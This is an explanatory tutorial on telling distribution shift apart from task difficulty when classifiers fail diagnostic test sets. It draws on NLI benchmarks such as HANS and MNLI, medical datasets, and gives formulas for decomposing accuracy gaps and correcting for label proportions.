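# Separating distribution shift from task difficulty when a classifier fails a diagnostic test set

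## Why a low score on a diagnostic test set is ambiguous

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Its builders usually measure it on an original test set, which contains examples held back from the collection that supplied the training data. A diagnostic test set, or challenge set, is a separate labelled set built to probe one skill or weakness. Many classifiers score well on their original test set and much worse on a diagnostic one. The difference between the two accuracies is the performance gap, and quite different faults can produce the same gap.

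A well-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trained four models on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. They suspected that such models answer "entailment" if all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. To test this, they generated HANS, a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs in which this shortcut gives the right answer half the time. It fails, for example, when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors", which has the same words but is not entailed.

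BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Across the parts of HANS, it scored 95 to 99% when the correct label was entailment and 4 to 16% when it was not. That averages to about 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Newer results are similar for BERT but not for every model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports HANS scores of 52.4% for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment pairs right before any remedy was applied.

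### Explanations that fit the same number

BERT's lopsided errors are good evidence that it uses the shortcut. They do not settle why it does, or what the 29-point gap is made of. At least six explanations are possible:

- The label proportions differ. Entailment makes up about a third of MNLI and half of HANS. With exactly the same habits, BERT would score about 97% on a HANS made only of entailment pairs and 12% on one made only of the others.
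- The inputs are unfamiliar. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which gives a model another cheap way to get them right.
- The labelling rules differ. One MNLI pair carries the label "entailment" although the hypothesis credits a hospital statistic to a report that the premise never mentions. HANS is stricter about what follows from what.
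- The examples are hard, even for people. Crowdworkers got 76% on a sample of HANS, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study.
- The type of model cannot do the task. One of the four models, called DA, takes no account of word order, so it has no means of noticing that the doctors and the lawyer have swapped places.
- The training run was unlucky. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies got between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On pairs that swap subject and object they ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

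Some of these explanations look weaker than others for HANS. Crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so the shortcut was not what made HANS hard for them, and three linguists scored 97%. The researchers had to collect this evidence separately, because the accuracy figure alone would be the same whichever explanation was correct. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguishes two of the possibilities as "dataset weakness", a blind spot in the original data, and "model weakness", an inability of the model family, and adds that a failure can involve both.

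### Two distributions and three kinds of shift

Some notation makes the possibilities easier to keep apart. Let X be the input (in NLI, a pair of sentences) and Y the correct label. P is the distribution behind the training data and the original test set, and Q is the target distribution, the one behind the diagnostic set. For a trained classifier f,

performance gap = Pr_P[f(X) = Y] − Pr_Q[f(X) = Y].

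The classifier is the same in both terms. Apart from sampling noise, then, a gap can arise only because P and Q differ somewhere. To say where, it helps to write the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

A labeled example can be modeled by drawing a label and then an input with that label, or by drawing an input and then its label. Each kind of distribution shift changes one of these steps and leaves another fixed.

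Label shift changes the proportions of the labels but not the distribution of inputs within each label: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and then used during an outbreak. The disease looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it, so the probability that a patient with a given symptom has pneumonia changes. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% probability of having pneumonia. At a prevalence of 5%, the probability is 32%. P(Y|X) can therefore change under label shift even when the definition of pneumonia stays the same.

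Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the correct label for a given input: Q(X) ≠ P(X), but Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) simulates it by varying the proportion of book reviews to electronics reviews in Amazon data. A classifier trained mostly on book reviews is then tested on many electronics reviews, but the correct label for each review is the same as before.

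Concept shift changes the relation between input and label, so that Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). Moving the cut-off between positive and negative reviews is enough to cause it, even if the reviews stay the same. If a four-star review counts as positive in training but negative in the test, the correct label for the same text changes.

Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what X includes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. If X is only the text, the rule relating X to the label differs between the two product types, but if X also includes the product type, the rule is constant and only the inputs differ. Terminology also needs care, since Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), while González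 and colleagues call a change in label proportions "prior probability shift".

### Why a diagnostic set changes several things at once

The builder of a diagnostic set chooses inputs to test a particular skill and usually fixes the label proportions as well. The sentences in HANS come from templates and a small vocabulary of words such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "tourist", and a larger share of its pairs are entailment than in MNLI. In all of its non-entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so Q(X|Y) also differs from P(X|Y), and label shift alone cannot describe the change. González and colleagues describe a similar case from ecology. When one species of plankton blooms, the broad class it belongs to becomes more common, but the mix of species within that class also changes.

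Hupkes and colleagues classify HANS as a case of covariate shift. They also say that a covariate shift may come with a change in P(Y|X), and that in such cases they generally record the shift the experimenters controlled. Their classification is therefore a fair guide to what the builders of a test set intended, but it doesn't verify that the labels follow the same rule as the training data.

A change in the data can be both label shift and covariate shift. Suppose all positive examples lie between 0 and 1 on some scale, and all negative ones between 2 and 3. Cutting the share of positives from a half to a tenth changes neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X), so it fits both definitions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that this can happen when the input fully determines the label, which is roughly true of NLI. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes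 the stronger claim that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. An evaluator with a labelled diagnostic set is in a better position because they can use the labels to compare inputs within each class.

When a low score has several causes, the number of points attributed to each may depend on which one the evaluator removes first. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies changes in which the ratio of Q to P is a factor that depends on the input times a factor that depends on the label. Any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or to a covariate shift followed by a label shift. It is therefore sensible to settle the order before looking at the results.

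### Hard for whom?

Difficulty is a different kind of property from shift. An example is hard if a specified group is likely to get it wrong. Commonly used groups are people, a population of models, and a model family given sufficient training data. For a population of models, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, taking the average error of many models on each example. For a model family, difficulty depends on what that kind of model could learn, regardless of what it has learned so far.

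The same example can be easy for people and hard for a model. A human reader needs only elementary grammar to handle a swapped subject and object, but BERT trained on MNLI got 0% on those pairs in the original HANS experiment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then retrained the models on MNLI plus HANS-like examples that excluded the swap template. BERT got 100% on the swapped pairs, while DA, which does not represent word order, got 1%. Retraining did not always help with the excluded template. When the researchers held back passive sentences instead, BERT got 0% on the passives whose correct label was entailment.

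Under the definitions above, selecting the hardest examples from P already changes P(X). Covariate shift and difficulty are therefore not mutually exclusive, since covariate shift concerns how often an input appears and difficulty concerns how often a group gets it wrong. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues still want to separate a real change of distribution from a larger share of hard examples drawn from the same distribution, which is useful because the remedies differ. They warn that hand-built hard sets tend to change the mix of examples even within one level of difficulty, and that it may then be impossible to recover the score on the original distribution.

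In practice, hard and unfamiliar examples overlap for two reasons. First, rare constructions are often hard for people too. HANS contains sentences like "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leaves some readers believing that Jerry played the violin. Second, models trained on the same data will all miss whatever that data lacked, so measuring difficulty by their average error counts gaps in the data as difficulty. All 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development examples wrong. Some of those 526 have arguable labels, some need counting or world knowledge, and some are high-overlap pairs of a kind that is scarce in MNLI's training set.

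### What each diagnosis calls for

If label proportions account for the gap, the model may need no repair, and the evaluator should rescore it in a way that does not depend on those proportions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains that when only the prevalence of a disease changes, the old model remains usable with some loss of efficiency, but when the disease starts to produce a symptom differently, that symptom is no longer useful for detecting it.

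*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports on a fake-news classifier whose F1, a score combining precision and recall, fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067 on new topics. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recall on each class, fell only from 0.9910 to 0.9475. Much of the 18-point fall in F1 is therefore due to positives being rarer in the new data. The paper uses average precision to put the genuine loss at 5.2 points, but that measure also changes with the share of positives, so the 4.4-point fall in balanced accuracy is probably the safer figure.

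The right response to a low score depends on its cause. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) recommend reweighting or fine-tuning when the inputs have changed only slightly, and collecting new labelled examples when the inputs never occurred in training. If the relation between input and label has changed, they suggest new labels or extra input features. Checking the diagnostic set's own labels takes less work and should come first. If they are wrong or follow a different rule, someone should relabel the set. A different model is the obvious remedy only when the model family fails despite adequate data. If people also fail on the set, it is fair to compare the model's score with theirs.

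Finding a difference between the two sets does not decide among these explanations. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. The evaluator has to connect the difference to the errors. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does this for a toxicity classifier that was 1.3% less accurate on comments mentioning women. Its tests found a subgroup that lost accuracy through covariate shift. They found no evidence that the relation between comment and label had changed (p = 0.83), but this does not rule out concept shift.

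Label proportions come early in the order of checks because counting them costs almost nothing and a skewed set can spoil what follows. Liu and colleagues mention a diagnostic set in which every example has the label "contradiction"; a model fine-tuned on it simply learns to answer "contradiction". Where the budget allows, each check should cover several training runs, given how far the 100 copies of BERT spread. The order is:

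1. Read a sample of the labels, and count the label proportions in both test sets.
2. Calculate how much of the gap those proportions explain.
3. Separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, by reweighting both sets towards the inputs they share.
4. Fine-tune the model on a few diagnostic examples and retest it on both sets, a procedure called inoculation.
5. Make sure that the training data could have taught the task at all.
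6. Compare performance on examples of equal difficulty, with the reference group stated.

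## Checking labels and label proportions before reading the score

An evaluator can do most of this audit with the documentation of the two datasets and a spreadsheet. It asks four questions:

1. Do the two datasets use the same set of labels?
2. Does each label mean the same thing in both?
3. How many examples of each label does each dataset contain?
4. What does a guesser score by always giving the commonest label, and what does a model score when it receives only part of the input?

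The order matters, since there is little point in comparing the number of contradictions in two datasets that define contradiction differently.

### Different sets of labels

MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but HANS has only "entailment" and "non-entailment" because McCoy and colleagues often couldn't tell neutral from contradiction. For example, the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" could be neutral towards the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", since the actor may also have helped the judge. But the premise also suggests that he didn't, and NLI annotators often accept that as a contradiction.

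The models tested on HANS still gave three-way answers. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction scores before comparing them with entailment. If a model puts 40% on entailment, 35% on neutral and 25% on contradiction, taking the top label gives "entailment", while adding first gives "non-entailment". The choice made little difference on HANS because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. Merging the labels before training also gave similar results. For a model that spreads its probability more evenly, the score is worth reporting under both rules.

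Merging labels can change the baseline, which is the score a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. With three equally common labels, the baseline is 33%. If neutral and contradiction are merged into "non-entailment", always giving that answer scores 67%. The baseline is about 33% for MNLI, where BERT scores 84%, and 50% for HANS, where it scores 55%.

Merging neutral and contradiction also means that confusing them no longer counts as an error. Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a balanced three-label set. All of A's errors confuse neutral with contradiction, and all of B's confuse entailment with neutral. With two labels, A scores 100% and B still scores 80%. BERT's 84% on MNLI is lowered by any confusion between neutral and contradiction, but its HANS score is not. Rescoring MNLI with two labels can't lower the 84%, so the like-for-like gap is at least as large as the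 29 points usually quoted.

Merging the two labels other than entailment can't explain BERT's lopsided errors, though. A model choosing at random among three labels would get about 33% of the entailment pairs right and 67% of the others, whereas BERT is more accurate on the entailment pairs.

A different mismatch arises when the training data has a class that the test set lacks. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier to recognise six subtypes of breast tumour from gene activity. They tested it on two collections of patients whose labelling standard omits one of the six, claudin-low, so every claudin-low prediction counted as an error. In the larger collection, the classifier gave that label to 75 of 987 patients, and its accuracy was 73.76%. Restricting it to the five shared labels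 raised accuracy to 79.74% without retraining. In the smaller collection, the same restriction raised accuracy from 63.16% to 68.42%.

The higher figures are fairer, but choosing among five options is also easier than choosing among six, so anyone subtracting one score from another should first rescore the original test set on the same five subtypes. The number of classes also affects macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes. The same predictions scored 0.585 over six classes and 0.702 over five, because the missing class contributes a zero to the six-class average.

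The real collections also differed from the training data in label proportions, so to separate the two effects, the researchers simulated missing labels with and without other changes in proportions. With proportions otherwise unchanged, their correction changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 3.2 points. When proportions changed too, it raised accuracy by 5.9 to 7.9 points. The drop in accuracy from a missing class depended mainly on how common the class had been in training. Dropping claudin-low, 9.5% of the training data, lowered accuracy by 1.74 points. Dropping Luminal A, the most common subtype (35.7%), lowered uncorrected accuracy by 11.33 points, and correction reversed the whole drop, raising accuracy from 74.67% to 86.00%. The simulated patients came from a simple statistical model, so these numbers are a guide to the size of the effect, not a forecast for any particular hospital.

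The list of permitted labels has to come from the documentation, because automatic methods don't reliably show which classes are missing. A standard procedure for inferring label proportions from a classifier's predictions estimated that 7.5% of the larger collection was claudin-low, when none of it was. In simulated collections, the best of six automatic detectors identified the exact set of missing classes only 55% of the time.

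### Same name, different meaning

SNLI, an older and larger dataset similar to MNLI, pairs image captions with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. The workers were told to assume that both sentences describe the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". In earlier entailment datasets, which did not make this assumption, the pair would be neutral. A model trained under one convention and tested under the other loses points on such pairs even if it interprets both sentences correctly.

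Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, had to account for this when they built a diagnostic set from SNLI. They took sentences from the SNLI training data and replaced a single word or short phrase, using only words that also appeared in the training data. In one pair, a man holds a saxophone in the premise and an electric guitar in the hypothesis. The label is "contradiction", which is right only under the SNLI rule, since a man could hold both. To follow the rule, they asked three crowdworkers per pair whether the sentences described the same event and whether the second added information, and derived the label from the answers.

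Glockner and colleagues also tried adding other datasets to the training data. One was SciTail, a set of science exam questions whose only labels are "entailment" and "neutral". Adding it lowered the accuracy of two of the three retrained models and raised that of the third by about two points. The researchers suspected that differences between the datasets were responsible. The difference in labels is a plausible cause, because SciTail contains no contradictions and the diagnostic set contains little else.

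When two datasets define a label differently, the problem can be harder to notice than a missing label. In the tumour simulations, recording every Luminal B tumour as Luminal A, a closely related subtype, caused the largest recoverable loss, 12.0 points. Yet the uncorrected accuracy was 79.43%, higher than in the run where Luminal A was missing. Fairly high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two datasets define their labels the same way.

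A simple conversion rule does not always fix a difference in labelling. Claudin-low tumours resemble the basal-like subtype, but in a subset of 694 real patients, only 31 of the 64 that the classifier predicted as claudin-low were basal-like. Training with the two labels merged gave 76.90% on the larger collection, while leaving out the claudin-low training examples gave 80.04%. The safest check is to mix examples from both datasets, hide the labels and have annotators relabel them under the training guidelines.

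### Counting the labels

Once the labels are comparable, the evaluator can count them. The table compares a constant guess with the systems tested on five NLI sets. The last, WNLI, is a small pronoun-resolution task from GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018).

| Test set | Label proportions | Always the commonest label | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | about a third each | 35% | 67–84% |
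| HANS | half entailment, half non-entailment | 50% | 50–55% |
| SNLI | about a third each | 34% | 85–89% |
| Glockner and colleagues' set | 87% contradiction, 12% entailment, 1% neutral | 87% | 52–84% |
| WNLI | 65% non-entailment, 35% entailment | 65% | none above 65% |

On HANS, three of the four models had average scores within one point of what a program would get by always answering "entailment". WNLI has balanced labels in training but not in the test set, and no model did better than always guessing the same label. Wang and colleagues reported the score from that guess, 65.1%, for every model, so these scores can't be used to compare the models.

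The set by Glockner and colleagues has the most uneven labels, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than every system in the paper, including a program that looks up word relations in the lexical database WordNet and scores 85.8%. Accuracy on this set is therefore a poor measure of lexical knowledge, since a constant guess that uses none outscores a program that has it. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, only 6.7 points above the constant guess. The researchers warn that the skew makes the set unsuitable for training or as a main evaluation, and recommend using it alongside the original test set.

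The skew hurts these models because contradiction is the label they handle worst. One of them, Decomposable Attention (the DA model of the HANS experiments), scored 97.5% on synonym pairs, which are mostly entailments, and about 46% on all the others. The next section calculates how many points of the gap the skew explains. It can't explain all of them, because accuracy also varies widely among pairs with the same label. On contradiction pairs alone, another model, ESIM, scored 40.2% when the swapped words had never appeared together in a contradiction in the training data, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times.

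A single number for the difference in proportions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the proportions match:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log[Q(y)/P(y)], summed over the labels y.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between test and training label proportions, using natural logarithms, is about 0.06 for HANS against MNLI with merged labels, and about 0.70 for the lexical set against SNLI. In *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023) calculated it for eleven tasks, one of which combines HANS with two other entailment sets. When a change of domain came with very different label proportions, giving a large model instructions and a few examples worked better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better when the topic changed. Waldis and colleagues point out that language models often become biased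 towards the label proportions they saw in training. This may explain the difference, but the domains also differed in other ways, such as text length.

#### Why GLUE's diagnostic set uses a correlation

GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI examples, which its builders made by editing natural sentences to show phenomena such as double negation. Each pair of sentences appears twice, with the premise and hypothesis exchanged. The labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. Because they are uneven, Wang and colleagues report a correlation between predicted and correct labels, called R₃, instead of accuracy. If a model gets c of N examples right, gives label k to p_k of them, and t_k is the number that truly have it,

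R₃ = (cN − Σ p_k t_k) / √[(N² − Σ p_k²)(N² − Σ t_k²)].

A perfect model has an R₃ of 1. Always guessing the same label makes the numerator zero, and the score is 0 by convention. On 100 examples with GLUE's proportions, always answering "entailment" gives 42% accuracy and an R₃ of 0. A model that also gets 42 right, but gives the three labels 34, 33 and 33 times, has an R₃ of about 0.13. In the paper, the best system reached 0.28, while six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples.

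The R₃ correlation does not reward a classifier for always guessing the same label, but it still depends on label proportions. A two-label classifier that gets 90% of each label right has a correlation of 0.80 when the labels are equally common and about 0.62 when one label makes up a tenth of the set. R₃ is therefore good for comparing models on GLUE's diagnostic set, but not for comparing one model's results on two sets with different label proportions.

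### Models that receive only part of the input

A constant guess uses only the label counts. A stronger baseline uses part of the input that should not be enough to give the answer. In NLI, this is usually a model that receives only the hypothesis, without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for constant guesses.

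It could do this because crowdworkers reused the same tricks when writing hypotheses. They added "not" or "nobody" for a contradiction, invented a purpose for a neutral sentence, and replaced "dog" with "animal" for an entailment. The example in SNLI's instructions did several of these things, which probably encouraged them. The baseline is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

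In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) compared hypothesis-only models with constant guesses on ten datasets. Their results show why a report should include both scores. On one dataset about adjectives, the hypothesis-only model and the constant guess both scored 85.3%, so the model's high score is no cause for alarm. On another, about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the constant guess, and beat the best published system, which had access to the premise.

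Running the baseline on both test sets can reveal part of a gap that is unrelated to the skill under test. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses, and it scored 32.7% and 36.4% respectively on GLUE's diagnostic set. Those scores are about 34 and 17 points lower than the results of Gururangan and colleagues, for models that cannot do inference because they never receive the premise. A full model that partly relies on the same clues will also lose points when they disappear.

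Wang and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude from these scores that their set is free of such clues. The test rules out clues that also work in SNLI or MNLI, but the diagnostic set could have clues of its own. Finding those would require training a hypothesis-only model on part of the set and testing it on the rest.

#### When the source gives the answer away

Partial information about the label can also come from outside the input. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examines 5,814 scans of mouse skulls pooled from 23 studies. A neural network trained to tell mutant mice from controls scored 87.2% on a test set with 211 of each. Always guessing the same label would score 50% on that set, so the label counts show no problem. But a classifier given only the name of each mouse's study scored 87.4%.

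Four studies that contributed no mutants supplied 78% of the controls. The network misclassified 4% of the test controls from those studies as mutants, compared with 68% of those from studies that did contribute mutants. In a second task, naming the altered gene, the network scored 84.8%, and a classifier given only records such as study, strain and sex scored 72.0%. Of the network's 20 errors on that task, 18 confused genes from the same study and strain. Such errors can be mistaken for biological insight because a single study tends to cover related genes.

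The network may still have learned some anatomy. Schuler and Schuler retrained it on 924 mice, chosen so that study, strain, age group and sex could not predict the label. Given a mutant and a control from the same group, the retrained network ranked the mutant higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences between scanning sessions could account for some of the difference from chance.

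Here the original score is too high, whereas in the tumour study a mismatch made a classifier look worse than it was. If someone later tested the network on mice whose labels couldn't be inferred from their study, the drop in score would look like a failure on the new data, even though much of it would be due to the flawed original test.

Diagnostic sets can have the same flaw. HANS comes from 30 templates, and every pair from a given template has the same label. A model trained only on MNLI can't exploit this, but a model retrained on HANS-like examples could learn to recognise the template and recall its label. McCoy and colleagues therefore held out some templates when they retrained their models.

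### What to publish beside a diagnostic score

- The labels of both datasets, any rule for converting between them, and whether the conversion happened before training or after prediction.
- The labelling instructions for both, and the results of relabelling a mixed sample.
- The number of examples of each label in the training data and in both test sets.
- The original test score, recalculated with the diagnostic set's labels.
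- A table of correct against predicted labels for each test set, before any merging.
- The scores of a constant guess and of a partial-input model on both test sets.
- A count of labels by source, whether the source is a template, an annotator, a hospital or a study.

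## Calculating how much of the gap comes from label proportions

Once two test sets use the same labels, an evaluator can use each set's label counts and class recalls to calculate how many points of the performance gap come from label proportions. Class recall is the share of examples with a given true label that the classifier gets right.

### Splitting the gap

Every example has one true label, so accuracy is an average of the class recalls, weighted by how common each label is. If r_P(y) is the recall for label y on the original test set and r_Q(y) is the recall on the diagnostic set, then

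original accuracy = Σ P(y) r_P(y)

diagnostic accuracy = Σ Q(y) r_Q(y)

with both sums taken over the labels y. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the version for two labels and point out that accuracy must then lie between the two recalls.

Suppose the training data and the original test set are 80% negative and 20% positive. The classifier gets 95% of the negatives and 60% of the positives right, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. The diagnostic set is half negative and half positive. Its recalls are 85% and 45%, and the accuracy is 0.65. Combining each pair of recalls with each pair of proportions gives four accuracies, two of them hypothetical:

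| Label proportions | Original recalls (95%, 60%) | Diagnostic recalls (85%, 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% negative, 20% positive | 88% | 77% |
| 50% negative, 50% positive | 77.5% | 65% |

The gap is 23 points. Changing the proportions first lowers accuracy from 88% to 77.5%, which attributes 10.5 points to proportions and leaves 12.5 for recall. Changing the recalls first lowers accuracy from 88% to 77%, which attributes 11 points to recall and leaves 12 for proportions.

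The order matters because the accuracy lost to new label proportions depends on the difference between the two recalls. Going from 80/20 to 50/50 replaces negatives with positives in 30% of the test set, which lowers accuracy by 30% of that difference. The difference is 35 points with the original recalls and 40 with the diagnostic ones, so the drop is 10.5 points with the former and 12 with the latter.

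Averaging the two orders removes the choice:

proportion part = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)] × [r_P(y) + r_Q(y)] / 2

within-label part = Σ [r_P(y) − r_Q(y)] × [P(y) + Q(y)] / 2

In the example, the two parts come to 11.25 and 11.75 points. They always add up to the gap, and neither test set serves as the baseline. The average is still a convention, so if the two orders give very different results, it is better to publish both.

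Cai and colleagues designed their method to split a loss of accuracy by inputs, but it also works with labels. It uses an intermediate, shared distribution that favours values common in both sets. With weights proportional to P(y)Q(y)/[P(y) + Q(y)], the shared distribution here has 68% negative labels. Changes in label proportions lower accuracy by 4.1 points from the original set to the shared distribution and by another 7.3 points from the shared distribution to the diagnostic set. The total is 11.4 points, close to the simple average. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two steps is somewhat arbitrary.

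#### Two published diagnostic sets

Label proportions can also hide part of a gap. BERT's recall on HANS is about 97% for entailment and 12% for the rest. With MNLI's label proportions, those recalls would give an accuracy of about 40%, instead of the 55% they give with HANS's equal split. If the calculation changes recalls first and then proportions, the equal split therefore makes the gap about 14 points smaller. If it changes proportions first, their effect is close to zero, provided that BERT's recalls on MNLI are about equal. Either way, label proportions don't help explain why BERT does worse on HANS.

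Glockner and colleagues' word-substitution set is the opposite case, because it consists mostly of contradictions, which models handle worst. The DA model gets 97.5% of the synonym pairs right and 46% of the rest. If we treat these figures as rough recalls for entailment and contradiction, DA scores about 52% on the set and would score about 72% if the two labels were equally common. The skew then accounts for about 20 points of a gap of at least 33 if we change the recalls before the label proportions. If DA's recalls on SNLI are about equal, changing the proportions first again gives almost nothing, and the average of the two orders is about 10 points. The calculation leaves out the neutral pairs because there are too few to estimate their recall reliably.

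#### Quick checks

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that if only the proportions change, accuracy can't fall below the lowest class recall. A lower score therefore rules out proportions as the whole explanation. In the worked example the lowest recall is 60%, so a change in proportions could produce the diagnostic score of 65%. But with the original recalls, the test set would have to be (0.65 − 0.95)/(0.60 − 0.95) = 86% positive, and the diagnostic set is 50% positive. Baygin and colleagues use the same formula to recover the prevalence, meaning the share of positives, when a paper reports only accuracy and the two recalls.

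The recall estimates also have sampling error. With 100 diagnostic examples per label, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 55% for the positive recall of 45%, and from 77% to 91% for the negative recall of 85%. The 1.5-point difference between the two orders is small by comparison.

### Correcting a classifier that leans towards the common label

The split treats the recalls as fixed, but they depend partly on the training proportions. A classifier trained on data that is 80% negative tends to label ambiguous inputs negative, which helps on the original test set and hurts on a balanced one. Label proportions can therefore lower the diagnostic score in two ways. The diagnostic set contains more of the label that the classifier handles badly, and the classifier favors a label that is no longer the more common one. Rescoring with the original proportions corrects only the first effect,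 so the evaluator has to change the classifier's answers to correct the second.

Bayes' rule shows how. In the training conditions, P(y|x) is proportional to P(y) P(x|y). Under label shift the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so Q(y|x) is proportional to Q(y) P(x|y). The unknown P(x|y) cancels, which leaves

Q(y|x) = [Q(y)/P(y)] P(y|x) / Σ_k [Q(k)/P(k)] P(k|x).

The formula multiplies each label's predicted probability by the ratio of that label's new proportion to its old one, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker already called it well known in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It requires no retraining, but the predicted probabilities must be reasonably accurate.

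In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for positives and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for negatives, so the correction multiplies the odds of "positive" by 4. A predicted probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. The correction raises these odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63, which changes the answer from negative to positive. The corrected probability exceeds 0.5 when the original odds exceed 1 to 4, so the correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2.

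How much accuracy this recovers depends on the distribution of the classifier's scores. Suppose the scores of negatives and positives follow two bell curves of equal width. At the new threshold, recall falls from 95% to about 82% on negatives and rises from 60% to about 84% on positives. On a balanced set with unchanged inputs within each label, accuracy would rise from 77.5% to about 83%. The classifier's lean toward the more common label would then account for about half of the 10.5-point gap. The rest would remain because the balanced task is harder. With a 50/50 split, the classifier can no longer use the label proportions to help classify ambiguous inputs, as it could with an 80/20 split.

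Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of each class from three medical datasets and tested them on sets with a 20/80 split. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. They created the skew by leaving out cases from one class, which almost guaranteed that the label shift assumption would hold. Gains on a real diagnostic set are likely to be smaller.

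Correcting for label proportions would make BERT's errors on HANS worse. Non-entailment pairs outnumber entailment pairs two to one in MNLI, so a classifier that had only learned the training proportions would lean towards non-entailment. BERT instead leans heavily towards entailment on HANS, and the correction would double the odds it assigns to entailment.

Unlike the uncorrected score, a corrected score also measures how well the classifier would do if it were given the label proportions of the diagnostic set. For the set by Glockner and colleagues, the correction would multiply the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 7. Much of any improvement would come from the information that the answer is usually "contradiction", which is unrelated to knowledge of words. It is best to publish the uncorrected score with the corrected one beside it.

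### Estimating label proportions without labels

An evaluator can count the labels of a diagnostic set. Estimating label proportions is useful for unlabelled data, such as the inputs a classifier receives after deployment. Two methods are common, and both assume label shift.

#### The confusion-matrix method

A confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. Under label shift, those rates are the same on the new data, so

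Q(answer i) = Σ_j P(answer i | true label j) Q(j).

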